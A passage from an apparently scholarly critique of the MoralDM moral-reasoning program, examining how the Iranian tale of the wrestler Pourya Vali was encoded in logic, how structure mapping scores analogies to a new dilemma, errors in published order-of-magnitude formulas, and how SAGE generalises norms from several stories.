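> Pourya Vali is a wrestler, and nobody is as famous. He will wrestle a young athlete from a province. He goes to a mosque and sees the athlete's mother praying. Pourya Vali says that somebody's son will wrestle Pourya Vali, and that somebody helps another person win so that a third can buy a house with some money. He believes that the athlete needs the money more than Pourya Vali performs some action. He believes that somebody wins a match and that something will break an old woman's heart. He has two options. The first keeps his reputation. The second is to lose a match, which risks his reputation and helps the athlete buy a house. He makes the old woman happy by choosing the second. If he intends her happiness and the other results of the second option, those results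 have high moral value.

The next table lists the main differences and the statements they come from. The last column gives a judgment, based on the rules Dehghani prints in another appendix, of whether correcting the statement would change MoralDM's verdict.

| In the English text | In the logic | Would a correction change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| The mother says the prayer. | `(senderOfInfo say15252 PouryaieVali)` makes Pourya Vali the speaker. | Probably not. No printed rule depends on who speaks. |
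| By winning, Pourya Vali keeps his status. | `(agentRetaining keep17408 option17207)` makes the option the keeper. | It could, for the worse. A rule requires the option in this position. |
| His winning would break the mother's heart. | `(isa break16687 BreakingEvent)` records a breaking, and the winner is a placeholder. | Possibly, if the program then counted her grief as a harm. |
| The athlete needs the money more than Pourya Vali does. | `(isa do16423 PurposefulAction)` turns "does" into a separate action. | Not by the printed rules, though a main reason for losing is missing. |
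| The woman who prays is the one he makes happy. | `mother14943` prays and `mother16819` becomes happy, with no link between them. | Probably not, if the retellings contain the same split. |
| Winning is one of his two choices. | The possible win has no link to `option17207`, the first option. | Probably not. The rules use only the reputation attached to the option. |
| There is no statement of moral worth. | `(hasHighMoralValue (DrsCaseFn DRS20758))` gives high moral value to what he intends. | Yes. The analogy depends on it. |

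This is partly due to the simplified text, which describes the option of winning and continues, "This would keep his status." The parser resolved "this" to the option, which is a reasonable reading of an awkward sentence. "Pourya Vali would keep his status" would have been a better rewriting.

Correcting only the logic would break one of MoralDM's rules, which finds the choice that benefits the main character by searching for a reputation that the *option* retains. With Pourya Vali's name in that position, the rule would no longer identify winning as the self-interested choice. The encoding and the rule share this odd convention, so a modeller has to change both together.

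The broken heart involves a different kind of mistake. Persian and English share the idiom, so a literal translation keeps its meaning. The meaning is lost when the story is converted to logic, where the idiom becomes an event of breaking that happens to a heart. The program classes the heart as the seat of feelings but doesn't conclude that the woman would be sad. MoralDM's list of events with negative value includes dying, starvation, layoffs and harming a person, but not breaking. The program therefore has a statement about her happiness if Pourya Vali loses but no usable statement about her grief if he wins.

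### Why a comparison can hide the mistakes

Structure mapping compares encodings with each other, not with the story. If the parser also wrongly records Ali as the speaker of the prayer in his own dilemma, the two mistaken statements match, because Pourya Vali corresponds to Ali, and the match adds to the similarity between the cases.

Correcting only one of the two encodings makes the match worse. Suppose a developer improves the parser and re-encodes Ali's case with the mother as the speaker. Pourya Vali is still the speaker in the stored story, but he already corresponds to Ali and cannot also correspond to the mother. The statement about who speaks no longer aligns, so the similarity score falls even though the new encoding of Ali's case is more accurate.

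People who encode all their stories with one version of one parser may therefore never notice such errors. The errors become visible when somebody adds a story from another source, asks the program to explain its answer, or writes a rule that uses the faulty statement. For example, a rule that gave weight to a relative's plea would expose the statement that has Pourya Vali pleading with himself. Good verdicts on retellings of the same story are weak evidence that the encoding is faithful, because the retellings probably contain the same faults.

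### Who supplied the moral?

The English text ends when Pourya Vali loses on purpose, and nothing in it describes this as admirable. The logic includes a conditional statement that what he intends has high moral value if he intends to make the old woman happy, risk his reputation and help the athlete to buy a house. Dehghani reports that EA NLU determined the moral value of each base story "semi-automatically", and cites Tomai for the method. The simplified story contains no sentence from which a parser could derive the high moral value of Pourya Vali's intentions.

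Tomai and Forbus argue that partial automation limits tailoring. It does so for statements about mosques and matches, but it gives much less protection to a statement of moral worth, where a modeller's expectations could do the most damage.

The rules supply more of the moral. MoralDM accepts an analogy only if the intention it transfers to the new case also has moral value, and the printed rules specify which intentions qualify. Risking or sacrificing one's own life qualifies, as does helping a young person towards an event that honours them. This last condition seems to describe the marriage in Ali's table-tennis match. It does not describe expensive clothes for a mother or buying a house, so nobody could have learned it from Pourya Vali's story. All three rules also exclude choices that hurt Muslims, which fits the value variant of the boy soldier's story, where the boy would die to stop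 Bosnian buses.

The program therefore gets limited information from the story itself. The comparison matches Ali's losing to Pourya Vali's and transfers the label from one intention to the other, but people supplied both the label and the conditions under which it still applies after the transfer. The program applies a norm that people attached to an example, rather than learning one from the story.

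One defence is that members of a culture don't work out the moral from the events alone either. They hear the story from somebody who admires the wrestler, and the culture passes on that admiration with the story. A model that left it out would be unfaithful in another way. This is a good reason to store a moral with each story, but the moral should come from the tellers. For Aesop's fables, a modeller can at least compare the encoding with a printed lesson. Tomai evaluated his interpretations of the fables by whether they captured the intended lesson. The text of the wrestler's story does not allow this check.

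The moral a reader takes from the story can also change the verdict. Majzooban's page quotes a couplet by Pourya Vali, sung in the *zurkhaneh*, the traditional Iranian gymnasium. It advises anyone who wants knowledge to learn modesty, because a river never waters high ground. If the story teaches generosity to the needy, the mother's request for expensive clothes gives Ali little reason to lose. But if it teaches a champion to humble himself, what she wants matters less, and losing may be right in both versions. The modesty reading might explain why 65 per cent of the Iranian students who read about the clothes still wanted Ali to lose, though Dehghani did not ask them which lesson they had in mind.

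A modeller can test how much the program's results depend on the label by deleting it and rerunning the variants. Under the printed rules, no intention would then have moral value, so the program would have to treat the marriage and the clothes alike. If a program's success depends this heavily on one statement, its documentation should record who wrote that statement and on what evidence.

### Checks and what they cost

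Back-translation is the most familiar check. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the text back into the first language, and someone compares the result with the original. For a ten-sentence story, this takes a bilingual person perhaps an hour or two. It would have exposed the missing "try" in the challenger's version. But a skilled translator may fix a clumsy sentence without saying so, and an idiom that exists in both languages, such as the English and Persian phrases for a broken heart, can survive both translations even though a program will misread it.

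The same method works on logical statements. Someone who has not read the story turns them into prose, as in the paraphrase above. This takes longer and requires a person who can read the notation, but it quickly exposes misplaced speakers and missing links. The writer has to resist making sense of the statements, because writing "the mother" for both `mother14943` and `mother16819` hides a fault that the paraphrase should reveal.

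A cheaper method is to ask questions that a reader must answer from the logic alone. Someone who knows the original story writes them before seeing the encoding:

- Who says the prayer?
- Whose mother would be heartbroken?
- Who needs the money more?
- Did Pourya Vali lose on purpose?
- Had he ever lost before?
- What will the money buy?

A reader of the printed encoding could correctly answer the questions about purpose and money, but would get the one about the prayer wrong and find no clear answer to the other three. The modeller can reuse the questions whenever the parser changes. However, they cover only what their writer thought to ask, so the modeller will miss a statement that the encoder added unless there is a question about it, such as "Does the story call his choice admirable?"

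#### Two encoders and an overlap score

Having a second person independently encode the same stories roughly doubles the most labor-intensive part of the work, so a large project would do it only for a sample. A good interface makes it practical on a larger scale. *Extending and Evaluating a Platform for Story Understanding* (2009) describes an experiment that measured agreement between annotators who encoded stories with a graphical tool.

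A common measure of overlap is twice the number of shared statements divided by the total number of statements in the two encodings. It is 1 if the encodings are identical and 0 if they share no statements. Character names are arbitrary, so the scorer must first pair each character in one encoding with at most one in the other, choosing the pairing that makes the most statements match.

Suppose a careful encoder writes 40 statements about the wrestler's story. Five of them concern the woman: she is the athlete's mother, she prays, she is old, her heart would break, and she becomes happy. Another encoding also has 40 statements and agrees on the other 35, but it splits her into two women, as the printed logic does. The athlete's mother prays, and a different old woman could be heartbroken or happy. The best pairing matches the original woman with the second one, which keeps three of the five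 statements. The encodings then share 38 statements, and the overlap is

2 × 38 / (40 + 40) = 0.95.

Despite its high score, the second encoding has lost the connection between the woman Pourya Vali pleases and the opponent he helps. An encoding that left out only the mosque and the other province would score almost the same. The encoders should therefore agree beforehand on which statements a verdict depends on, such as who loses, whether he means to, what he gives up, who benefits and what the money is for. They can then report their agreement on those statements separately and investigate every disagreement.

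For yes-or-no judgements, the encoders also have to allow for agreement by luck. Suppose they go through 20 consequences in a set of stories and decide whether the hero intended each one. Each encoder says yes 16 times, and they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80 per cent. Two people who said yes that often at random would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

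(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38.

If kappa were 0.38, the encoders would probably need a clearer definition of intention. Even with a high kappa, both could be wrong, because two outsiders trained on the same manual may misread a story in the same way.

#### Review by people who know the story

Members of the community can catch errors that match the English text but not the tale. They don't need to read logic if somebody gives them the literal paraphrase. The criteria in *MET* (2026), a project on moral reasoning in several languages, are a useful starting point. The translated situation should be coherent, keep to one topic, read naturally and preserve the meaning. For example, a sentence in which Jane proposes something must not become one in which she rejects it.

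The criteria also cover cultural adaptation, such as replacing foods, holidays or gestures that readers elsewhere would not recognise. Adaptation makes sense for a questionnaire, such as the one Dehghani adapted for the American students, but in a case library it would remove evidence about the community that told the story. If a reviewer thinks a mosque will puzzle foreign users, the modeller should keep the mosque in the story and add a note.

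This review is probably the slowest check to organise. A project has to find several people from different parts of the community, pay them, and decide what to do when they disagree. Machine translation costs almost nothing by comparison. Skórski paid about 200 dollars to translate his 50,000 posts. A project that saves money on translation can spend it on reviewers.

Reviewers should state the story's moral in their own words before they see the encoder's version, because people tend to accept a reasonable answer that somebody has already written. If some reviewers name generosity and others modesty, the library should store both lessons and record who gave each. The modeller can then run Ali's case under each lesson and see whether the verdict changes.

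## Judging a new case by comparison with a stored story

Once the story of Pourya Vali is in the case library, MoralDM can compare Ali's dilemma with it using the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner published in 1989 as an implementation of Gentner's theory. SME, which contains no information about wrestling or generosity, takes two lists of logical statements, finds the best way to line them up, and reports how well they fit and what the first list would add to the second.

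### Lining up two matches

Real encodings have around a hundred statements each, so the lists below are much shorter, invented versions. The target is the surface variant, in which Ali plays table tennis and the prize would pay for his opponent's marriage.

| | Wrestler's story (base) | Ali's dilemma (target) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `wrestler(PouryaVali)` | `tableTennisPlayer(Ali)` |
| 2 | `motherOf(mother, athlete)` | `motherOf(woman, opponent)` |
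| 3 | `losesTo(PouryaVali, athlete)` | `losesTo(Ali, opponent)` |
| 4 | `benefits(prize, athlete)` | `benefits(prize, opponent)` |
| 5 | `causes(3, 4)` | `causes(3, 4)` |
| 6 | `chooses(PouryaVali, 3)` | – |

In both lists, statement 3 describes an option, and only statement 6 records that somebody took it. Statement 5 connects two other statements: if the champion loses, the prize will benefit the other man.

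SME first finds local matches by pairing any two statements that use the same relation, then pairing their arguments in order. Statements 2 to 5 all have matches, but statement 1 does not because `wrestler` and `tableTennisPlayer` are different terms. Pourya Vali is paired with Ali only because both are the first argument of `losesTo`.

Some local matches may contradict each other, so SME next checks them for consistency. Each item in one list can correspond to only one item in the other. If two statements correspond, their arguments must correspond too. The matches above are consistent because the athlete always corresponds to Ali's opponent.

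SME then groups each match with everything beneath it and merges the groups that are compatible. The `causes` group contains the loss, the benefit, both men and the prize. The `motherOf` group contains the woman and her son. Both groups match the athlete to the opponent, so they merge into a single mapping. When groups conflict, SME builds alternative mappings and returns up to three.

Scores guide the merging. Every correspondence gets an initial score, and matched relations pass some of theirs down to their arguments, so a correspondence in a deep structure scores higher than an isolated one. Suppose, as a simplification, that each correspondence starts with 1 point and each matched statement passes half its score to each of its arguments. The `causes` match has 1 point, so it raises `losesTo` and `benefits` to 1.5 each. The athlete and the opponent each start with 1 point and get 0.5 from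 `motherOf`, 0.75 from `losesTo` and 0.75 from `benefits`, for a total of 3. The scores of all the correspondences add up to 13.

A long story would score higher than a short one just because it has more statements, so the total needs normalising. Dehghani divides the total by the size of the scenario. Blass and Forbus divide it by the score the target gets when SME matches it with itself. In this example that score is 14.5, so the normalised score is 13 / 14.5, or about 0.90.

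Finally, SME draws candidate inferences. Statement 6 has no partner, but it is connected to statement 3, which has one. SME replaces Pourya Vali with Ali and the wrestler's loss with Ali's, which produces `chooses(Ali, 3)`, meaning that Ali chooses to lose.

### When the prize buys clothes

In the structure variant, Ali is a wrestler and the prize would buy his opponent's mother expensive new clothes. Two of the target's statements change:

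- Statement 1 becomes `wrestler(Ali)`, which now matches the base.
- Statement 4 becomes `benefits(prize, woman)`.

The new statement 4 still uses `benefits`, so SME matches it locally, pairing the athlete with the woman. But `losesTo` pairs the athlete with the opponent. The `causes` match would pair the athlete with both, so SME rejects it. The best remaining mapping keeps `wrestler`, `motherOf` and `losesTo`, and drops `benefits`.

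| Correspondence | Marriage, table tennis | Clothes, wrestling |
|---|---|---|
| `causes` | 1 | – |
| `losesTo` | 1.5 | 1 |
| `benefits` | 1.5 | – |
| `motherOf` | 1 | 1 |
| `wrestler` | – | 1 |
| Pourya Vali and Ali | 1.75 | 2 |
| athlete and opponent | 3 | 2 |
| mother and woman | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| the two prizes | 1.75 | – |
| Total | 13 | 8.5 |
| Target matched with itself | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Normalised score | 0.90 | 0.59 |

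The score falls although the two stories now share a sport. Much of the drop comes from the way scores pass downwards. If every correspondence counted as 1, the clothes version would match on six of nine and score 0.67. The combined variant, with both table tennis and clothes, also loses the `wrestler` match and scores 0.48.

However, the candidate inference that Ali chooses to lose does not change, because Statement 6 depends only on the loss, which still has a counterpart. SME also proposes that his loss would make some prize benefit his opponent, which is false in this version. SME has measured the difference between the two requests but has not drawn any moral conclusion from it.

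The result also depends on the word `benefits`. An encoder who kept closer to the text might write `buys(athlete, house)` for the wrestler's story, `marries(opponent)` for the table-tennis version and `buys(opponent, clothes)` for the clothes version. Because the wrestler's story and the clothes version would both contain `buys`, the clothes version would match on all five of its statements and score a perfect 1. The table-tennis version would lose its `causes` match and fall to 0.55. This would reverse the ranking that the Iranian students' answers suggest, even though every statement would be true to its story.

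### Three conditions for accepting the analogy

MoralDM does not accept every candidate inference. In Dehghani's dissertation, an analogy has to meet three conditions:

1. The normalised similarity score is above 0.45.
2. The outcomes of the two choices stand in the same order-of-magnitude relation in both cases, such as "almost equal" or "far apart".
3. If the intention in the stored case has moral value, the corresponding intention in the new case has it too.

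Dehghani chose the threshold of 0.45 by picking four dilemmas at random from his test set, trying values from 0.6 down to 0.35 in steps of 0.05, and keeping the one that worked best. He then tested the program on those dilemmas too, so its analogical results probably overstate its performance somewhat. A threshold that suits short dilemmas about convoys and bombs may also be wrong for folktales, and it would need retuning if a developer normalised the scores differently.

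The second condition is meant to stop the program from applying a precedent to a case that needs a different kind of reasoning. If choosing between saving 1,000 lives and saving 999 is a close call, but choosing between 1,000 and one is not, a verdict on the first case should not decide the second. Ali's case involves no such numbers, so this condition probably has little effect there.

The wrestler's story depends on the third condition, which does not appear in the 2008 papers. In the invented example, all three versions of Ali's dilemma score above 0.45, and Dehghani reports that the real encodings of the variants also all passed the threshold. The handwritten rule separates them by giving moral value to helping a young man marry but not to buying his mother clothes. Structure mapping produces a recommendation to lose in all of them, and the rule cancels it when the prize would buy clothes.

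When several stored cases pass all three conditions, MoralDM recommends the choice that most of them support, and settles a tie by average similarity. A very close precedent therefore has no more weight than a less similar one unless there is a tie.

### The rules that run alongside

A second module applies fixed rules to the same case. The result depends on whether the case involves a protected value and whether the outcomes differ greatly.

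| Protected value at stake? | Outcomes far apart? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | the choice with the better outcome |
| Yes | No | doing nothing |
| Yes | Yes | the choice with the better outcome |

Dehghani describes the middle row as selecting the choice that does not violate a protected value. But in the famine case, people die whether or not the convoy changes course. His printed rule avoids this problem by selecting inaction.

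The rule module also helps to build the library. The analogical module needs stored cases to work, so when the library is empty, MoralDM uses the rules to solve the first case and stores it with the decision and the reasons for it. MoralDM can then match later cases to it, so an analogy may only repeat a verdict that came from the rules. The verdict in the wrestler's story comes instead from what Pourya Vali did.

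If both modules give the same answer, MoralDM reports it, and if only one gives an answer, MoralDM uses that one. When the two conflict, the version in the three 2008 papers always follows the rules. The version in Dehghani's dissertation uses the closest analogue's answer if that analogue is similar enough to the new case, and otherwise follows the rules. Dehghani does not give a figure for the similarity threshold. Blass and Forbus, writing six years later, describe the original MoralDM as following the rules in a conflict. They cite the 2008 papers, so they are describing the earlier version.

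The answer in Ali's case depends on this detail because the rules recommend winning. Under the 2008 arrangement, Pourya Vali's story could match perfectly and still have no effect on the answer. Anyone who reimplements MoralDM to use cultural narratives has to follow the dissertation on this point.

Blass and Forbus's own system avoids the conflict, because its rules only establish facts about the case and analogy alone makes the decision.

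### Recomputing the famine example

Both modules rely on the order-of-magnitude relation. It is supposed to capture the finding that people pay less attention to numbers when a protected value is at stake. MoralDM uses a simplified version of a system that the computer scientist Philippe Dague designed for engineering problems, and Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, give the fullest of the 2008 accounts. For two outcomes with utilities *A* and *B*, there are three relations:

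- *A* and *B* are close if |*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|).
- One is greater than the other if |*A*| ≤ *k* × |*B*|.
- They are distant if |*A* − *B*| > *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|).

The number *k* lies between 0 and 1. A higher *k* lets a bigger difference count as close, which makes the program less sensitive to quantity. MoralDM first sets *k* to 1 − |*A* / *B*|. It then calculates an adjustment, ε, which is *k* / (1 − *k*) if *k* is below one half and (1 − *k*) / *k* otherwise. The program adds ε to *k* if there is a protected value and subtracts it otherwise.

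In the famine, diverting the convoy saves 1,000 people and kills 100, for a utility of 900. Leaving it alone has a utility of −900. The papers and the dissertation report that *k* starts at 0 and ε is 1, so the protected value raises *k* to 1. They conclude that the outcomes are close. Rules for protected values then apply, and the program leaves the convoy alone, as most of the original participants did.

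The printed formulas do not give this result. The starting value is correct, since |900 / −900| is 1 and *k* is 0. But ε is then 0 / (1 − 0), which is 0, not 1, so the protected value changes nothing. Using the printed ε of 1 does not give the result either. With *k* at 1, the outcomes are close only if they differ by 900 or less. Since 900 and −900 differ by 1,800, they are distant, and the rule module should divert the convoy.

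No permitted value of *k* could change this, because when one utility is positive and the other is negative, the difference between them is always larger than either one. The same problem affects the example in the *MoralDM* paper, where a traffic programme can save 200 lives in one area or 50 in another. The utilities are 150 and −150, which differ by 300, yet Dehghani and colleagues call them almost equal.

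One possible explanation is that the program ignored the minus signs, which would make the famine outcomes identical and therefore close at any value of *k*. But they would also be close without a protected value, and the papers report that they would be distant without one.

The formulas work better with the number of deaths under each choice, 100 and 1,000. With these inputs, *k* starts at 0.9 and ε is about 0.11. With a protected value, *k* rises to about 1.01, slightly above its permitted maximum, and the limit for closeness is about 1,011. The difference is 900, so the outcomes are close. Without a protected value, *k* falls to about 0.79 and the limit to about 789, so the outcomes are distant. Both results match the published ones, which suggests that the formulas were meant for two quantities with the same sign.

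This repair reveals a deeper problem, which is that the starting value of *k* places the difference between any two positive numbers exactly on the boundary between close and distant. Any increase in *k* therefore makes them close, and any decrease makes them distant. If a protected value were at stake, one death and a million deaths would count as close. The calculation would then only indicate whether a protected value is at stake, and the last row of the rule table would apply only if something else lowered *k*.

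The causal structure of the dilemma can lower the program's sensitivity to numbers, but the sources disagree about when. In the restaurant dilemma, throwing the bomb acts on the source of the harm, while throwing a guest acts on a victim. The 2008 papers make the program less sensitive to numbers when the bomb is thrown, and the dissertation makes it more sensitive. The dissertation's version fits the experiments better, because participants were more willing to save the larger group by throwing the bomb. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani and colleagues describe raising the sensitivity when an action causes harm indirectly, while the other accounts describe lowering it.

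The working program's calculation must have differed from the one printed in the papers, because the printed version would have made the rule module divert the convoy, and the papers report that it did not. The analogical module could still work despite the error. Its second condition requires only that two cases have the same relation, so the famine and traffic dilemmas would still match if the program mislabelled both as "distant".

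### Tests on psychologists' dilemmas

The researchers tested MoralDM on dilemmas from Ritov and Baron and from Waldmann and Dieterich. They counted an answer as correct if most human participants had given it.

| Test | Whole program | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight dilemmas from both studies | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Twelve dilemmas from Ritov and Baron | 11 | 8 | 11 |

In the first test, the library started empty and grew as MoralDM solved each of eight dilemmas. Analogy failed on the first, because there was nothing to compare it with, and on two others whose causal structure differed too much from the stored cases. In one of these, a torpedo is about to kill six soldiers, and destroying it will kill three others elsewhere. The rules answered all eight correctly, so analogy did not improve the result. The researchers added only correct decisions to the library. A program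 in use would have nobody to screen its decisions, so it could reuse its own mistakes as precedents.

Analogy contributed more to the second test. The rule module failed on four dilemmas because it lacked the necessary knowledge. In a dilemma about Israeli settlements, for example, it had no rule under which Israelis might treat the land as a protected value. The analogical module matched this dilemma to one about a nature preserve, where the stored decision was not to trade the land away. It solved three of the four dilemmas this way and failed on the last.

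The dissertation says that the analogical module always fails on the first case of each experiment, but that cannot be true of the second test. The module failed on only one dilemma in that test, and the rules couldn't solve that dilemma either. If the library had started empty, that dilemma would have had to come first. Nothing would then have entered the library, so analogy would have failed on the second dilemma too. The score of 11 makes sense only with the procedure in the *MoralDM* paper, which stored the other eleven dilemmas, with their solutions, before each comparison.

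A program that always recommended inaction might have done as well as MoralDM on Ritov and Baron's twelve dilemmas. Blass and Forbus point out that doing nothing is always the right answer in the dilemmas they left out of their own study. If those include all twelve of Ritov and Baron's, the simpler program would have scored 12, one more than MoralDM. The significance levels in the papers are consistent with a comparison with coin tosses, which is a much weaker standard. The dilemmas about bombs and trolleys are a better test because the right answer varies.

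In the third experiment, the researchers built 254 libraries, one for each possible selection of one to seven of the eight dilemmas. They tested each library on the dilemmas it did not contain, using analogy alone. As the libraries grew, the share of correct answers rose steadily and the share of cases without an answer fell. The share of wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant.

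Dehghani takes the result as evidence that the program learns from experience. This is fair in that more precedents let it answer more questions, but they did not make it less likely to be wrong. The significance tests used only seven averages, one for each library size, so they could easily have missed a real increase in errors. The figure for the largest libraries comes from just eight trials, of which six were right and two were wrong.

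Blass and Forbus later reported much better results, including perfect scores for an exhaustive search through libraries of seven stories. They say their eight dilemmas are the ones used in the 2008 experiment, but all eight come from Waldmann and Dieterich, whereas half of the 2008 set came from Ritov and Baron. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to different test cases.

### How matching fails

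The simplest failure is that no stored story resembles the new case. Every score falls below the threshold, so the analogical module gives no answer and the program falls back on its rules. The program can easily detect this, but a user who asks about Ali and gets the answer "win" cannot tell whether the library had a relevant story. The program should report that it found no precedent, since the likely remedy is to collect more stories.

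A misleading surface match is harder to notice, because the score is high and the program gives a definite answer. The two restaurant dilemmas, for example, are each other's closest surface match. If the library contains only the version in which somebody throws the bomb onto the patio, the program may apply that version's verdict to the other and recommend throwing a guest.

To address this, Blass and Forbus added a check for candidate inferences that the target already contradicts. One reason in the stored solution is that the victim's death was not a means of saving the others. In the new case, the rules have already established that it is a means, so the system rejects the match and tries the next one. The same check could reject the false inference in the clothes version of Ali's dilemma, but only if the encoding stated that the prize would not benefit his opponent.

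Sometimes the encoding omits the relation that matters, so two cases that people judge differently get nearly the same score and the same verdict. The modeller can detect this by comparing the marriage and clothes versions and checking which correspondences change. If `causes` appears in both versions or in neither, the encoding does not capture the reason for the sacrifice. A single case will not reveal the omission, particularly if the program happens to answer it correctly, and neither will the inference check, which can only find contradictions between encoded statements.

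Stories can also conflict. Suppose the library contains Pourya Vali's story and two tales about athletes who refuse to throw a match. Pourya Vali's story matches Ali's case with a score of 0.90, and the others each score 0.50. If all three meet the conditions, the vote is two to one for winning. The rules also recommend winning, so the modules agree. The closest precedent therefore cannot override the rules, and the final answer does not show that the stories conflicted.

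The voting system can overcount oral tales. If the library stores each recorded version separately, a tale with five versions gets five votes, while a tale from a schoolbook gets one. The verdict could then depend on how many people the collector interviewed about each story. Giving each tale a single vote would fix the count but wouldn't settle which story should prevail, so the program should show the user the stories on both sides, with their scores and the statements that match.

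## Drawing general norms from several stories

MoralDM compares a new case with every story in its library. This is quick with three Iranian tales, but a whole community's library might contain thousands, each with about a hundred statements. Blass and Forbus also consider this implausible as a model of human memory, since people who hear about Ali's match don't go through every story they know.

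A single precedent also contains incidental details. Besides the reason for his sacrifice, Pourya Vali's story includes a mosque, a wrestling match and an old woman, and any of these can raise the score of a case that resembles the story only superficially. One story isn't enough to identify which details matter, but comparing several with the same lesson might be, because the details that vary among them are probably incidental.

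### Retrieving a few candidates

*MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994), short for "many are called but few are chosen", proposes a two-stage way to avoid the exhaustive search. The first stage reduces each story to a content vector, a list of how often each relation and type of entity occurs in it. The program scores each stored story by multiplying its counts by the matching counts for the new case and adding up the results. In the second stage, SME compares the new case in full with the highest-scoring stories, up to three.

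The first stage is fast because it ignores who does what to whom. In the shortened encodings used to explain SME, each term occurs once, so the total is the number of terms two stories share. Pourya Vali's story shares four terms with the table-tennis version of Ali's dilemma, in which the prize pays for a marriage. It shares five with the wrestling version, in which the prize buys expensive clothes, because both contain `wrestler`. The content vectors record that somebody benefits from the prize, but not who. SME scores the marriage version higher, at 0.90 versus 0.59 for the clothes version, but it can only compare stories that pass the first stage. If the library also contained fifty anecdotes about table tennis, Pourya Vali's story might not pass when Ali plays that sport.

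Forbus, Gentner and Law designed the first stage to reproduce people's tendency to recall cases by surface similarity. The Iranian students fit this pattern less well, since many thought of Pourya Vali even when Ali played table tennis. If they remembered the tale as an outline, as Dehghani suggests, a model of their memory would need outlines in its library too.

### How SAGE merges stories

The Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine (SAGE) builds outlines of this kind. It takes stories one at a time and follows these steps:

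1. Use MAC/FAC to find the most similar item already in the pool, which may be a single story or a generalisation built from several.
2. If the similarity score is above a set threshold, merge the new story with that item. Otherwise, keep the story separate in case a later one resembles it.
3. When merging, keep all the statements from both and combine those that match. If they name different characters or objects, replace these with an abstract entity, so that Pourya Vali and the farmer become "a person".
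4. Give each statement a probability, which is the share of the merged stories that contain it.
5. When comparing the generalisation with a new case, ignore statements whose probability is below a cutoff.

Calling this share a probability is a little misleading because it describes the stories in the pool, not how many people in the community accept the norm.

### Three stories of sacrifice

The table below gives invented encodings of the three Iranian stories, each with seven statements. Blass and Forbus, in *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction* (2022), set the cutoff at 0.6, partly so that a statement found in two of three cases would be kept.

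| Statement | Wrestler | Farmer | Boy soldier | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person has two options. | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| One option would help others. | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| That option would cost or endanger something of his. | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| He chooses that option. | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| He would be endangering his life. | – | yes | yes | 0.67 |
| The option would protect many people. | – | yes | yes | 0.67 |
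| He is a champion. | yes | – | – | 0.33 |
| He helps someone who needs money more. | yes | – | – | 0.33 |
| A mother prays for her son. | yes | – | – | 0.33 |
| A train is coming. | – | yes | – | 0.33 |
| An enemy is attacking. | – | – | yes | 0.33 |

As a rough substitute for SME's score, we can count shared statements. The farmer's and boy soldier's stories share six of seven, or 0.86, while the wrestler's story shares four of seven with each, or 0.57. All three merge if the threshold is 0.5, and the first six statements survive the cutoff. If the encoders have also marked each hero's intention as morally good, the resulting norm is:

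> If a person can protect many people by risking his own life, he should do so.

This norm does not describe Pourya Vali, whose life was never in danger. If the program applied the norm to Ali, it would infer that he was risking his life and that his defeat would protect many people.

A higher cutoff produces a broader norm because it removes conditions. At 0.7, only the first four statements remain, and the norm becomes "If a person can help others at a cost to himself, he should do so." This norm covers Ali, but under it he should lose for the expensive clothes as well as for the marriage. Neither norm expresses the lesson Dehghani drew from the wrestler's story, that the powerful should help the needy, because only one of the three stories illustrates it.

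A merging threshold of 0.8 would work better here. The farmer's and boy soldier's stories would still merge, but Pourya Vali's would stay separate until the collector found another tale about a powerful person who gives way. Some of the Iranian students mentioned a tale about another wrestler that might fit.

### Ten tellings of one tale

Suppose a collector records ten tellings of the wrestler's tale and one telling of each of the other two tales, and SAGE merges all twelve. The next table shows the probabilities under four ways of counting.

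| Statements | Three stories | Twelve recordings | Weighted by family | Wrestler's tale split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two options, help, cost, choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| life in danger, many protected | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| champion, needier person, praying mother | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| train | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| enemy | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

With twelve recordings and a cutoff of 0.6, the norm no longer includes the danger to life but does include the mother's prayer. A champion should now make a sacrifice to help a needier person when a mother is praying for her son. The probabilities would be the same if the ten recordings of the Pourya Vali story were unrelated tales about ten different champions. Those tales would be good evidence that the community admires champions who give way, whereas ten tellings of one story mainly show that the collector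 visited ten households that know it.

A simple correction is to group the recordings into families, one for each tale, and give each family a total weight of 1. Each of the ten tellings of the wrestler's tale then counts as a tenth, and the probabilities return to their values for three stories. Weighting also gives sensible values to details that vary within a family. If seven of the ten tellings mention a house, weighting lowers its probability from 0.58, just below the cutoff, to 0.23.

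However, the resulting norm depends on how the collector groups the tellings into families. If she files the tellings with a house and those without one as two tales, the probability of the danger to life falls to 0.50 and it drops out. The statements about the champion also have a probability of 0.50, so only the broad norm about making sacrifices to help others remains.

Equal weights also leave out popularity, although a tale that everyone cites arguably represents the community better than one that few people know. The number of recordings is a poor measure of popularity, so a better weight for each tale would be the number of respondents who cite it. If twice as many people cite the wrestler's tale as cite either of the others, the probabilities are the same as in the last column.

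Weighting can't help if the ten tellings merge only with one another, as they would with a threshold of 0.8. The generalisation would then contain a single family, and its high probabilities would show only that the tellings agree. The program should therefore report how many families support each norm as well as how many recordings. Blass proposes treating a norm as learned once the core of a generalisation stops changing and the program's moral labels consistently match the user's. The number of families matters here because near-identical retellings would stabilise the core very quickly.

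### Eight confusable dilemmas

In their 2015 experiment, Blass and Forbus tested whether merging improves moral judgements, using four pairs of dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich. In each pair, as in the two restaurant cases, a death is a side effect of the rescue in one dilemma and the means of the rescue in the other.

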